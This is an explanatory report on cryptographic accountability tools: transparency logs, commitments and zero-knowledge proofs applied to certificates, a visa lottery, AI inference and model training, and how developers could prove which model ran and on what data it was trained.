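The best-established public logs record web certificates. When someone visits their bank's website, the browser checks a certificate, a signed statement from a certification authority that a particular cryptographic key belongs to the bank. Browsers trust many authorities, and any of them can technically issue a certificate for any website. A single careless or hacked authority can therefore help a criminal impersonate the bank, and the bank used to have no reliable way of finding out.

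Certificate Transparency, which Google engineers developed, makes such certificates visible. The certificate authority submits each certificate to a public log and receives a signed timestamp, in which the log operator promises to add the certificate within a fixed time. The website sends this timestamp to the browser with the certificate, and the browser can refuse certificates that lack one. Anyone who has seen a timestamp can later ask for the inclusion proof. If the operator can't supply it, the timestamp is signed evidence that the operator broke its promise.

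The logs let the bank find a wrong certificate, though they don't prevent an authority from issuing one. The bank, or a monitoring service it pays, checks every new entry for the bank's name. The bank can then ask the authority to revoke the wrong certificate, or ask browser makers to stop trusting the authority.

Authorities often log a "pre-certificate", an announcement of the certificate they are about to issue. The specification treats a wrong pre-certificate as a wrong certificate, even if the authority never issues the final version. In September 2015 Google found in the logs a pre-certificate for google.com that it had not requested. It came from Thawte, an authority owned by the security company Symantec. Symantec blamed internal testing and initially reported 23 unauthorised test certificates, but Google searched the logs and found several more within minutes. After looking again,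 Symantec reported another 164 certificates covering 76 domains, as well as 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered. Google then required Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016. Symantec complied because Google could make Chrome warn users about its certificates.

Since 2018, Chrome and Safari have required evidence that new public certificates have been logged, and Firefox began requiring it in 2025. The logs now hold billions of entries, but an inclusion proof for a log with a billion entries contains only about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

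Much of this success comes from the browsers' refusal to accept unlogged certificates. A criminal who hides a certificate for a bank from the log can't use it on most visitors. The remaining weakness is that a timestamp is only the log operator's promise to include the certificate. Browsers could ask the log for an inclusion proof each time, but the operator would then learn which website the person was visiting. Laurie and colleagues therefore prefer that the website send the proof.

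### Software and AI models

Software updates present a similar problem. An attacker who steals a developer's signing key can send a malicious update with a valid signature to a single victim. If the victim's computer accepts only updates that appear in a public log, the attacker has to enter the malicious update in the log, which leaves public evidence of it.

Sigstore, an open-source project launched in 2021, runs a public log of software signatures. It ties each signature to an existing identity, such as an email account, so developers don't have to guard a signing key for years. The in-toto framework covers the steps before release. The project's owner lists the steps and who may carry out each one, and those people or their tools sign hashes of the files they received and produced. If a tester approved one file and someone else packaged a different one, the hashes don't match. SLSA (Supply-chain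 Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of graded requirements for the build process, such as isolating the build machine from developers who might tamper with it.

Azarang notes that in-toto and SLSA check only what cooperating producers have recorded under the frameworks' own rules, and that in-toto explicitly does not assess whether the list of steps is sensible. If the triage company's list contained no test on children, its release could still pass every check.

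The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has extended the approach beyond certificates. In June 2026 it published SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), a design set out in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026). SCITT is a Proposed Standard, the entry level of the IETF's standards track. *SCITT Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026), a companion document that was still a draft in May, describes how programs should communicate with a SCITT log.

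Under SCITT, the triage company could sign a statement that the model with hash 9f3a… ranked 970 of 1,000 patients as urgent. An independent "transparency service" would check the signature, confirm that the statement met its admission rules, add it to a log and return a signed receipt. The receipt contains an inclusion proof, so the hospital can check it without contacting the service. A sample receipt in the standard, from a log with eight entries, contains three hashes, as in the tree above. If the test report is confidential, the company can register only its hash.

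The service also has to log its admission rules. Otherwise it could reject an awkward statement and later claim that its rules had always excluded such statements. With the rules in the log, an auditor can repeat the admission checks for every statement using the rules in force at the time.

Birkholz and colleagues warn that a log may list statements in a different order from the one in which people made them, because people sign each statement before submitting it. This affects the company's claim that it set the pass mark before the test. If the company registers a memo dated 10 January on 13 February, the day after the test, the log proves only that the memo existed by 13 February. To prove the order, the company has to register the memo before it runs the test.

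Developers have begun to use the same tools for AI models. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool that signs all of a model's files together, optionally using Sigstore. A hospital that downloads the triage model could use the tool to check that its files are exactly the ones the company signed.

Apple addressed the harder case, in which the model stays on the company's servers, when it introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024. These servers handle AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Apple publishes a hash of every software release for them in a public, append-only log. The phone follows the same method as the browsers and sends a request only to a server whose secure hardware attests that it is running a logged release. To receive requests, a release built to spy on one customer would therefore have to appear in the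 public log. Apple also promised to publish the software so that researchers could inspect it. The design depends on the hardware correctly reporting what it runs and on someone actually examining the releases.

### DeepMind's ledger for patient data

In 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI company in London, proposed a log of this kind for hospitals. Its health division ran Streams, an app that alerted clinicians to patients with possible acute kidney injury. *Trust, confidence and Verifiable Data Audit* (Suleyman and Laurie, 2017) described a planned ledger that would record each time DeepMind's systems used a patient's data. Each entry would include the reason, such as checking a blood test against the health service's algorithm for kidney injury. Laurie also co-wrote the Certificate Transparency specification, and the plan again used a Merkle tree. Hospital staff would have been able to search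 the ledger in real time and set alarms for unusual activity. Hospitals or national bodies would have checked its integrity, so it did not need the heavy computation of a blockchain.

In July 2017, four months after the announcement, the British data protection regulator ruled that the Royal Free hospital trust had broken the law when it gave DeepMind patients' details to test Streams. In its reply to its independent reviewers, DeepMind Health (2017) promised to launch the first steps of the ledger later that year. The company said it was still developing the ledger in a statement printed by the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) the following June. The plan to move Streams and its team to Google Health UK became public in November 2018, according to the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust. Google Health later decided to shut the app down, and another customer stopped using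 it at the end of July 2021, according to an update to Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust's *Trust updates technology partnership to continue improvements to patient care*. It is unclear whether any hospital ever used the ledger.

Suleyman and Laurie acknowledged that the hardest problem for their proposal was ensuring "no blind spots", meaning that no program could read patient data without creating an entry in the ledger. If one could, the ledger would be intact but still misleading. They expected that ruling this out would require mathematical proofs about the software, expert audits of the code and the data centre, and possibly hardware that outsiders could trust. A Merkle tree does not help with this problem, because it protects only the entries that reach it.

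### False entries and missing ones

A sealed log shows that an entry has not changed since someone sealed it. If an employee typed 970 when the result was 930, the log preserves the 970, and every proof for it succeeds. Birkholz and colleagues state that registering a statement proves only who made it, and that the maker may be mistaken or lying. The log is still useful because the company can't later deny having made the claim. If the hospital's own server recorded 930, the hospital can use the signed entry to show that the company's claim contradicts its record.

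Companies can also register some statements and hold back others. The standard's advice is to reject any statement without a receipt from a trusted service. This works for certificates and software updates, which are useless to their makers unless somebody accepts them, but not for a failed safety test, which the company has no need to show anyone.

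## How can people check that a secret rule was applied consistently?

A tax authority can't publish its rule for choosing whom to audit, because tax cheats would adjust their returns to avoid the warning signs. It can't publish other people's returns either. Suppose it picks Maria, who runs a small business and criticised the authority in a newspaper last year. She wants to know whether it used the same rule for her as for everyone else, or whether an official singled her out. A tamper-evident log doesn't answer this, because she could verify that nobody had altered the log, but the authority would not let her read it.

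In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) designed a way for the authority to answer Maria while keeping the rule secret. She is asking about what they call procedural regularity, which means that the authority treated her under the same procedure as everyone else and that nobody designed that procedure to disadvantage her in particular. The idea comes from American due process law. In 1894 the Supreme Court held that a woman had received due process because general laws, rather than laws made for her individually, had determined her rights.

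For decisions made by software, they want four guarantees:

1. The authority used the same rule for every decision.
2. It fixed the rule, and reliably recorded it, before it knew whom the decisions would affect.
3. Anyone who has the rule and the inputs can reproduce each decision.
4. If a decision involves chance, nobody with an interest in the result controlled the random input.

### Sealing the rule in advance

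The authority begins with a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. Suppose the secret rule is to audit anyone whose travel expenses exceed 30 per cent of their income. In January, before any returns arrive, the authority computes

c = H(r || m)

The authority uses a hash function H to compute c = H(m, r), where m is the document that contains the rule and r is a random number. It publishes c as a commitment and keeps m and r secret. To open the commitment later, it reveals m and r, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with c.

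A commitment has to be hiding, meaning that c reveals nothing about m. A plain hash of m would not be enough, because Maria's neighbour could guess a short document such as "no audit" and hash it to check. With a 32-byte random number r in front of m, the neighbour would also have to guess r, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values.

The commitment also has to be binding, so that the authority can't open c as a different document. That would take a second pair of r and m with the same hash, which nobody can feasibly find. The length of r must be fixed. Otherwise an authority that had committed to the rule "do not audit charities" could claim that "do not" and the space after it belonged to the random number, and open c as "audit charities".

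If the authority prints c in a newspaper or an official gazette, everyone knows the latest date it could have written the rule. But the authority could still seal gibberish, or claim to have lost r when a court asks for it. The court would know that something was wrong, but not what. When a party deliberately destroys electronic evidence, American courts can presume that the evidence was unfavourable to that party. Kroll and colleagues suggest applying the same presumption when an envelope won't open.

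### Connecting the rule to the decision

By itself, the January commitment doesn't show that the authority used the rule when it got to Maria. The authority therefore publishes three commitments:

- A, to the rule
- B, to Maria's tax return
- C, to the decision in her case

It adds a zero-knowledge proof that applying the rule in A to the return in B gives the decision in C. Every taxpayer has a different B and C, but all the proofs refer to the same A.

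Cryptographers require such a proof to meet three conditions, which *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) sets out for audits of AI models. First, an honest prover can always convince the checker. Second, a prover can convince the checker only if it has a rule, a return and a decision that fit together. Third, the checker learns nothing except that such a rule, return and decision exist.

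It may seem impossible to prove this without showing the rule. The authority's software first turns the whole calculation, including the hashes inside A, B and C, into a long list of equations between numbers. A correct calculation satisfies all of them. In simplified form, one common kind of proof then works like this:

1. The authority commits to every number that appears in the calculation.
2. The checker picks a random multiplier for each equation.
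3. The authority takes the error in each equation (the left side minus the right), multiplies it by that equation's multiplier, and proves that the total is zero.

If the calculation is correct, every error is zero and so is the total. If even one equation is off by 5, the total is zero only if the random multipliers happen to cancel the error. The software chooses from so many possible multipliers, often more than 2¹⁰⁰, that this practically never happens. The authority has to commit to its numbers before it sees the multipliers, or it could choose false numbers whose errors cancel. To keep the numbers secret, it mixes random masking values into its answers. Its software can also derive the multipliers from a hash of the commitments, whose output the authority can't control, so that a single published proof convinces everyone and the authority doesn't have to repeat the process for each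 sceptic.

| Who | What they receive | What they can establish |
|---|---|---|
| The public | A, and a B, C and proof for each taxpayer | One sealed rule, unchanged since January, produced every sealed decision |
| Maria | Also the means to open her own B and C | The authority used her real return and told her the real result |
| A court | Also the means to open A | What the rule says, and whether it is lawful |

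The authority can open A to the judge alone, under a confidentiality order, and the judge can check that it is the document from January. If Maria never sues, the rule stays secret.

The same problem arises elsewhere in law. *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of borrowers who must reveal personal data to qualify for a loan and firms that share secrets in negotiations that may fail. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes a similar system for government access to encrypted data, where even the legal rules may be secret. Its records can't be backdated, and anyone can check that they comply with the hidden rules.

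### The visa lottery of 2012

Kroll and colleagues tested their design on the Diversity Visa Lottery, through which the United States offered up to 50,000 immigrant visas a year to people from countries that send few immigrants. The lottery's rule is public, but the applicants are secret. A computer puts the applicants in random order, and the State Department invites those at the top of the list, within limits for each region and country.

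The department posted the results of the 2012 lottery on 1 May 2011. People soon complained that almost all the winners had applied on 5 or 6 October 2010, the first two days of the application period. According to the D.C. Circuit (2012), the federal appeals court that later heard a lawsuit about the lottery, the department had received almost 15 million applications, and about 22,000 winners had seen their results by the time it closed the website. The department cancelled the results on 13 May and later ran the lottery again.

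The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* (2011) found that 98 per cent of those selected had applied on the first two days of the 30-day application period. With a steady flow of applications, the figure should have been about 7 per cent. Those selected also included several members of the same families. In November 2010 managers had decided to replace a commercial statistics program, which had worked for years, with a new one written by a contractor. The new program contained a coding error. The same contractor wrote, tested and ran it, and tested only the limits for each region and the total number of winners, not whether the order was random. The department's own team for independent checks took no part. The company that ran the old program didn't know about the new one and was preparing to run the lottery as usual.

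Nextgov's *Visa Lottery Halted by Computer Glitch* (2011) reported that the department said it had no evidence of an intentional act. Applicants had to take the department's word for this. Some already suspected that the government favoured certain people, and winners could face reprisals at home from anyone who believed the visa was a reward for helping American agencies.

Publishing the code might have let a programmer find the error, but it could not have ruled out a rigged draw. The software apparently took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, which supplies different ones each time, so anyone who reran the program would get different winners even if the original draw was honest. Officials could also have run a correct program many times and kept the list they liked best.

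Publishing the list of applicants would have exposed people who didn't want their governments to know they had applied. The department could have published record numbers instead of names, but officials could then have waited for the draw and assigned the winning numbers to their friends.

### Running the lottery on four applicants

The redesign replaces all the program's random choices with one random number, the seed. A fixed formula turns the seed into as many random-looking numbers as the program needs, so anyone with the seed can repeat the draw exactly. But someone who could choose the seed could try millions of values in a few minutes and pick one that favours a friend.

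No single source of seeds is beyond suspicion. A cheat can put some of the ping-pong balls for a public draw in the freezer and pick out the cold ones. An employee of an American lottery association installed software on the computer that drew the numbers, used it to buy winning tickets and received a ten-year sentence in 2015. The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes new random numbers every few minutes. Some people distrust this source because an earlier NIST standard for generating random numbers probably contained a secret weakness planted by American intelligence. Kroll and colleagues therefore recommend mixing several sources.

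Suppose Amina, Boris, Carla and Daniel are competing for two visas. The draw might go like this:

1. Before applications open, the department publishes commitments to its software and to a secret number, 412. A refugee charity publishes a commitment to its own number, 905.
2. After the deadline, the department publishes a commitment to each of the four applications. Nobody can add or change one from now on.
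3. At a public ceremony, three balls give the number 268.
4. The department and the charity open their numbers. The sum is 412 + 905 + 268 = 1,585, and the last three digits, 585, are the seed.
5. The program gives each applicant a ticket. It multiplies the seed by a number derived from the application, divides by 101 and keeps the remainder. The two lowest tickets win.
6. The department publishes a commitment to the results, with a zero-knowledge proof that the sealed software, the sealed applications and the seed produced them.

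| Applicant | Number from application | Ticket with seed 585 | Ticket with seed 586 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | 17 | 47 (wins) | 64 |
| Boris | 42 | 27 (wins) | 69 |
| Carla | 63 | 91 | 53 (wins) |
| Daniel | 88 | 71 | 58 (wins) |

Amina and Boris win. The commitment prevents the department from changing its number from 412 to 413 after the ceremony, which would have made the seed 586 and given the visas to Carla and Daniel. Even if the balls are rigged, the seed is unpredictable as long as the charity chose its number at random and kept it secret. The rules also have to cover the case where the charity sees the balls, works out the winners and refuses to open its envelope. For example, they could require the charity to leave a copy of its number with a court beforehand.

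A real lottery would use a hash function and much longer numbers, because applicants could exploit arithmetic this simple when they fill in their forms.

Daniel can open the commitment to his own application and recompute his ticket, 71. He can verify from the proof that two sealed applications had lower tickets, though he never learns whose they were. Boris can show a suspicious official in his home country that his visa came from a draw the American government could not manipulate.

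This design would not automatically have caught the error of 2012. If the department had committed to the faulty program, the proof would have correctly shown that the faulty program produced the results. But because the lottery's rule is public, the department could have published the formula for the tickets and proved that the results followed it. There would then have been no valid proof for the faulty program's results. Maria doesn't have this protection because the tax rule is secret, so someone with the power to open A has to find any mistake in the authority's program.

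### What the proofs leave unproved

Officials could invent applicants by adding four fictitious people to the four real ones before step 2. Each visa would then have a one-in-two chance of going to an entry they controlled, and they could pass it on to anyone they liked. Every proof would still succeed, and although Daniel can check that his own application is on the list, he can't check that the other seven belong to real people. Kroll and colleagues admit this gap and point to research on electronic voting, where election officials face the same problem with invented ballots.

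If a program hands out random numbers in sequence, officials could work out the coming numbers and move a friend to a lucky place in the queue. They therefore have to commit to the order of the decisions before anyone knows the seed. In the example above, the order makes no difference because the ticket depends on the application itself.

A consistently applied rule can still be wrong or target one person. The tax authority could give extra weight to returns from people who share Maria's sex, postcode and birth month, which might describe only her. Committing to the rule in January does little to prevent this, because the authority already knew about Maria. A further zero-knowledge proof could show that the rule uses only permitted inputs, such as income and expenses. The proofs can't show whether 30 per cent is a sensible limit for travel expenses, which is a question of policy.

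All of this has to be part of the software's original design. A program that takes random numbers from its operating system and keeps no record of them can't produce such a proof afterwards.

### Proving the output of a large model

In principle, the scheme also works for machine learning. With a zero-knowledge proof, the hospital could check which triage model is ranking its patients even if the model stays on the company's servers. A would be a commitment to the weights of version 3.2, B to a patient's measurements and C to the ranking. The hospital would also need evidence, perhaps from the auditor who ran the safety test, that A contains the tested version.

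The obstacle has been that proving takes much longer than running the model. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that AI chips are fast because they use short, rounded numbers, while proofs need exact arithmetic with whole numbers. The prover must also account for every intermediate value, commit to those values and move them in and out of memory. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, puts the total at about 600 billion numbers for a text of 16,384 tokens (words or parts of words) and a model with 32 billion weights.

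In November 2025, the technique still looked impractical for large language models. *DiFR* (2025) cited one system that took 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights. It estimated that another, zkLLM, would need 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion. That estimate assumes a separate proof for every token, and newer systems avoid most of this work by proving a whole text at once.

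A year later, several systems could handle much larger models in minutes:

| System | Model | Proving speed | Proof size | Time to check | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 388 seconds per run | 183 kB | 2.4 seconds | Yes |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 53 tokens per second | 4.4 to 7.9 MiB | Not stated | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB | 19 seconds | No |
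| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | About 110 tokens per second | 18.78 MB | 17 to 21 seconds | Yes |

The figures for zkLLM (2024) come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). Those for Attestable, a start-up, come from a company blog post that Xia and colleagues cite. The speeds are only roughly comparable because the systems ran on different hardware and prove different things.

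FlashProve has handled the largest model, Maverick. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced it on 2 November as joint work with researchers at several universities and companies. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve runs on a single data-centre graphics processor with about 290 GB of ordinary memory. This is possible partly because Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for any one token. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, and one commitment covers about 16 million requests.

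FlashProve's speed figure is less impressive than it sounds because it includes all the text the model reads. Solberg, who built the competing Sable system, points out that by default each proof covers only one token of output. The proof shows that this token was the model's first choice after a 1,024-token passage. FlashProve processes 24 passages together, so a batch takes nearly four minutes. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard.

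Sable's proofs cover every token of a reply, the point at which it stops, and the random choices made in generating it. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so a company could generate ten answers and send the one it preferred. To guard against this, Sable takes its random choices from a seed that depends on a number supplied by the customer, much as the visa lottery uses outside sources. However, the proofs are not zero-knowledge. Someone who collected about 20,000 of them could work out the model's weights, so Solberg recommends the present version only for models whose weights are already public.

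Both systems prove the output of a copy of the model that uses whole numbers, and this copy's output sometimes differs from the original's. Sable's copy of Qwen2.5 ranks the same token first as the original does for 86.3 per cent of tokens in a standard collection of Wikipedia articles. FlashProve's copy differs from the original on 6.8 per cent of tokens in one set of texts and 9.4 per cent in another. These differences don't necessarily make the answers worse. Solberg's copies of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. But a company has to either serve the copy to its customers or accept that it can't prove some of the answers it produced honestly.

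In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to avoid the copy. The company runs its model as usual and commits to the intermediate results. The proof covers a random sample of the steps and allows for rounding. If half the steps are false, 20 random checks have about a one in a million chance of missing them all. Song's system makes between 153 and 315 checks, because a cheating company could keep trying until it got a lucky sample. At the default settings, a company can still skip just under half of the computation and pass. Swapping in a cheaper model would falsify nearly every step, so the system should catch that. Song's complete proofs so far are for much smaller models. The proof for one with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds.

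### Proving that a hidden model is fair

An outsider may want to check a property of the rule itself, such as whether a bank's secret credit model treats women and men alike. In a simple test described by Kroll and colleagues, the bank's program calculates each applicant's score twice, once with the sex reversed, and a zero-knowledge proof shows that the two scores are equal. This test doesn't catch a model that penalises something more common among women than men, such as a career break.

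Later systems prove more demanding properties, such as fairness. *FairProof* (2024) issues public fairness certificates for small neural networks that process tables of data. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) covers any model that gives people a score and accepts those above a threshold. A company using this method commits to the model and a set of example cases, adjusts its decisions until they satisfy a chosen measure of fairness, and proves that they do. Outsiders can then audit its decisions about real customers.

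Proving the model's output for thousands of example cases is slow. *FairZK* (2025) avoids this by calculating a limit on the model's unfairness directly from the model's weights and a few summary figures about the population. It produced a proof for a model with 47 million weights in 343 seconds. This is a large model for credit decisions, but Maverick is more than 8,000 times larger.

Someone still has to choose the measure of fairness. A bank can approve equal shares of women and men, or it can give the same answer to any two people with similar finances, but it often can't do both. Proof that it meets one measure is no evidence that it meets the other. Luck and colleagues also show that a certificate based on a known set of test cases doesn't guarantee similar results for new cases.

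### Who uses these proofs

Any agency can already use commitments and public random numbers at low cost. Zero-knowledge proofs of AI decisions are still mostly at the research stage. *Beyond Training* (2026), a September review of ways to govern AI systems in use, found that none of the four vendors it examined sold such proofs as a product, and rated the technique "Requires R&D". *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) considered zero-knowledge proofs for a funding agency that uses a secret model to assess applications, but chose attestation by secure hardware because the proofs were not ready for large language models.

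Both judgements predate FlashProve, whose code is now free to download. But noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that Anthropic presents it as a prototype and that Attestable describes its own figures as alpha results. According to the *AViD Workshop 2026* report, proving which version of a model is running appears feasible with current methods and commercially useful. Developers also have a reason to want such proof, because it would reveal tampering by an employee or intruder.

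FlashProve needs 72 to 94 times as much computing as running the model, which is too much to do for every request. A company could instead sign all its answers and prove one in a thousand, which would add about 7 to 9 per cent to its computing. It would have to sign before it learned which answers it must prove, so the choice would need a random seed that the company doesn't control.

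## Can a developer prove how a model was trained and tested?

Suppose the hospital suspects that the 1,000 patients in the safety test were also in the training data. A model trained on their outcomes could rank 97 per cent of them as urgent and still do badly with new patients. The company replies that it trained version 3.2 only on dataset D-12, which contains none of them. A signed list of inputs would support this if an independent service had run the training, but the company used its own computers, so it needs other evidence to convince the hospital.

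A developer could let an auditor repeat parts of the training, give the auditor a zero-knowledge proof, or train on hardware that signs a statement of what it ran.

| Method | What the hospital has to trust | What stays secret | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating parts of the run | The auditor, and a random sample | Nothing from the auditor | Roughly 1 to 20 per cent on top of training |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography | Data and weights, but usually not the training procedure | About 1,000 times the computing it covers, for large models |
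| Secure hardware | The chip's maker, and whoever can physically reach the chip | Data, weights and test questions | Moderate with AI chips, high without them |

### Repeating parts of the training

Training consists of many small steps. In each one, the training program runs a batch of examples through the model, measures the error and adjusts the weights:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

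The gradient describes how the error changes as each weight changes, and the learning rate sets the size of the adjustment. Anyone who has the old weights, the batch and the settings can repeat the step.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check whether large training runs obey rules. It relies on a record called a training transcript, which contains the settings, the data in the order of use, and copies of the weights saved at intervals. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original, so the auditor repeats only some segments between saved copies. For example, the auditor loads copy 412, trains on the batches listed for the next segment, and compares the result with copy 413. If the company had secretly added the test patients to that segment, the weights would differ.

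If a fraction f of the segments is false and the auditor checks k of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 5 per cent of the run is false and the auditor checks 60 segments at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 per cent. That chance is almost the same whether the run has a thousand segments or a million. The company has to commit to all its saved copies of the model before it learns which segments the auditor will check, because otherwise it could alter only the copies for those segments.

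The formula gives a lower chance of catching small deviations. If the company used the test patients in only one segment out of 1,000, 60 checks would have about a 6 per cent chance of finding that segment. Training on the patients so briefly would raise the test score less than training on them repeatedly, but the auditor can't assume that the effect was negligible.

### How forgers got round the first version

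Jia, Yaghini and colleagues introduced this kind of check in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), mainly to settle who owns a model. A thief who copies the weights would still lack the real developer's training transcript. Jia and colleagues argued that faking a transcript would take at least as much computing as training, because the thief would have to start from the finished weights and undo the training step by step.

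Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, disputed this within months. A forger can use any sequence of saved copies that passes the check, whereas the original scheme wrongly assumed that a forger had to retrace something like the real path. The original rules also let the forger choose convenient starting weights and data. In the crudest version, the forger declares that the finished weights were the random starting point. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed protection against low-compute forgeries as unsolved.

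In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) address a harder problem, because a thief wants to save computing, but a developer hiding forbidden data might be willing to use more of it on the forgery than on the training. They call a protocol that resists both a "proof of training data". They require the developer to fix the random seed in advance so that a forger can't choose the starting weights or the order of the data, which the seed determines.

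They also found a way to check every segment with little computing. It works because a model's error is temporarily lower on data it has just been trained on. Suppose the triage model's average error on unfamiliar patients is 0.40. Before segment 7, its error on the patients in that segment is about the same. Immediately afterwards it might be 0.33, and then it gradually rises again. If the auditor doesn't find this dip in the right place, the company probably made up the saved copy or skipped those patients. The dip appeared in experiments with GPT-2 and with models of up to 1 billion weights, and the checks added as little as 1.3 per cent to the computing needed for training.

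Choi and colleagues present their methods as useful tests rather than guarantees, and concede that an auditor will almost certainly miss a change to a few examples. The dip is evidence that the company used the patients it listed, but the hospital wants to know whether it also used others. Only repeating a segment can reveal unlisted patients with any reliability.

### Why two honest runs disagree

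Even an honest company's transcript won't match the auditor's results exactly. Chips round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. On a chip that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But if the chip adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. AI chips perform thousands of such additions at once. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) identifies the way specialised parts of these chips add numbers as a main source of the differences, which can occur even between two runs on the same hardware.

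The simplest remedy is to accept small differences. The auditor measures the distance between the two sets of weights and compares it with how far the weights moved during the segment. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) found that the rounding differences grow with the length of the segment. Short segments therefore allow a stricter check, but the developer has to save or hash the weights more often. *SciCheck* (2026) also checks short segments, and the developer posts the dataset, model design, settings and procedure before training starts.

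A tolerance also leaves some room for cheating, so other researchers try to eliminate the differences. Badash and colleagues describe two ways: switching off the chip features that cause them, and rounding intermediate results so that tiny errors disappear. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a June 2026 proposal by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, reports that forcing identical results added 1.6 to 8.2 per cent to the training time of a model with 7 billion weights on eight chips. The slowdown depends on how developers divide the work. If they split individual layers of the model between chips, the available settings for identical results can cut the speed of communication between the chips by 64 to 89 per cent.

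Outsiders may also be able to reproduce the rounding errors. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) describes software that imitates several types of NVIDIA chip and recomputes a model's output exactly, without needing the same chip. The errors are then useful evidence, because they depend on the hardware and software that produced the output. Cankaya demonstrated this for models in use, and reproducing training would be harder.

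### Checking while the model trains

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) describes the most developed successor to these methods, software that runs alongside the training program. For every update to the weights, it records a hash of the data and short fingerprints of the model before and after. The fingerprints connect each update to the next, so the developer can't swap in different weights between updates unnoticed. The software also picks 1 per cent of the updates at random, repeats them immediately and compares the results. It signs the records and chains them together.

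This removes the need to store thousands of copies of the model. On a model with 2 billion weights, it made training at most 19 per cent slower and used at most 11 per cent more memory. If the company hides extra data inside 300 updates, the earlier formula gives a chance of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent, that the software repeats at least one of them. In Liu and Sharma's experiments, the system detected nearly all swaps of training data that were large enough to corrupt a model, according to earlier research. It also detected added data, which Choi and colleagues' memory test did not detect reliably.

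The weak point is the program that signs the records, because it runs on the developer's own computers. Liu and Sharma scrambled its code to make it hard to take apart. They assume the developer can't copy, change or imitate it, but a wealthy developer with a strong motive might. A zero-knowledge proof could replace the program, but Liu and Sharma chose the program because it is faster.

All these methods have a secrecy problem, because whoever repeats a step needs the weights and the data. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes repeating the steps in a sealed facility with no network connection, where simple, trusted devices control what information leaves. The plan is to adopt zero-knowledge proofs instead if they become good enough.

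### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

With a zero-knowledge proof, the company could show that training on the committed dataset D-12 produced the weights of version 3.2, without revealing the dataset or the weights. If the proof covers every step from the starting weights onwards, it rules out undeclared data, and the auditor doesn't have to rely on a sample.

In 2023, Sanjam Garg and colleagues made early measurements of zero-knowledge proofs of training for logistic regression, a simple method that converts a weighted sum of measurements into a probability. Team member Policharla (2024) reports in a summary, *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, that for a 4-gigabyte dataset the proof took about 4,000 times as much computing as the training itself.

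Proving training is harder for neural networks because they have more weights and need more steps. *zkDL* (2023) took less than a second to prove each update for a network with 10 million weights. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system that combines the proofs of successive steps so that someone checking the training doesn't have to verify each one separately. Kaizen took about 15 minutes per step for an image-recognition network.

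The largest language models with proofs of training so far have 13 billion weights, and the proofs cover only fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts a finished model to a new task. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. According to Xia and colleagues, proving one step takes 122 to 249 seconds for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At 249 seconds each, proving 10,000 steps would take one chip 29 days.

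*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step, though Xia and colleagues note that it doesn't give the size of the model. More usefully, it reports that a whole run can produce a single proof of about 4 megabytes, which a laptop can check in less than a fifth of a second. The company would do nearly all the computing, and any hospital would have enough computing power to check the result.

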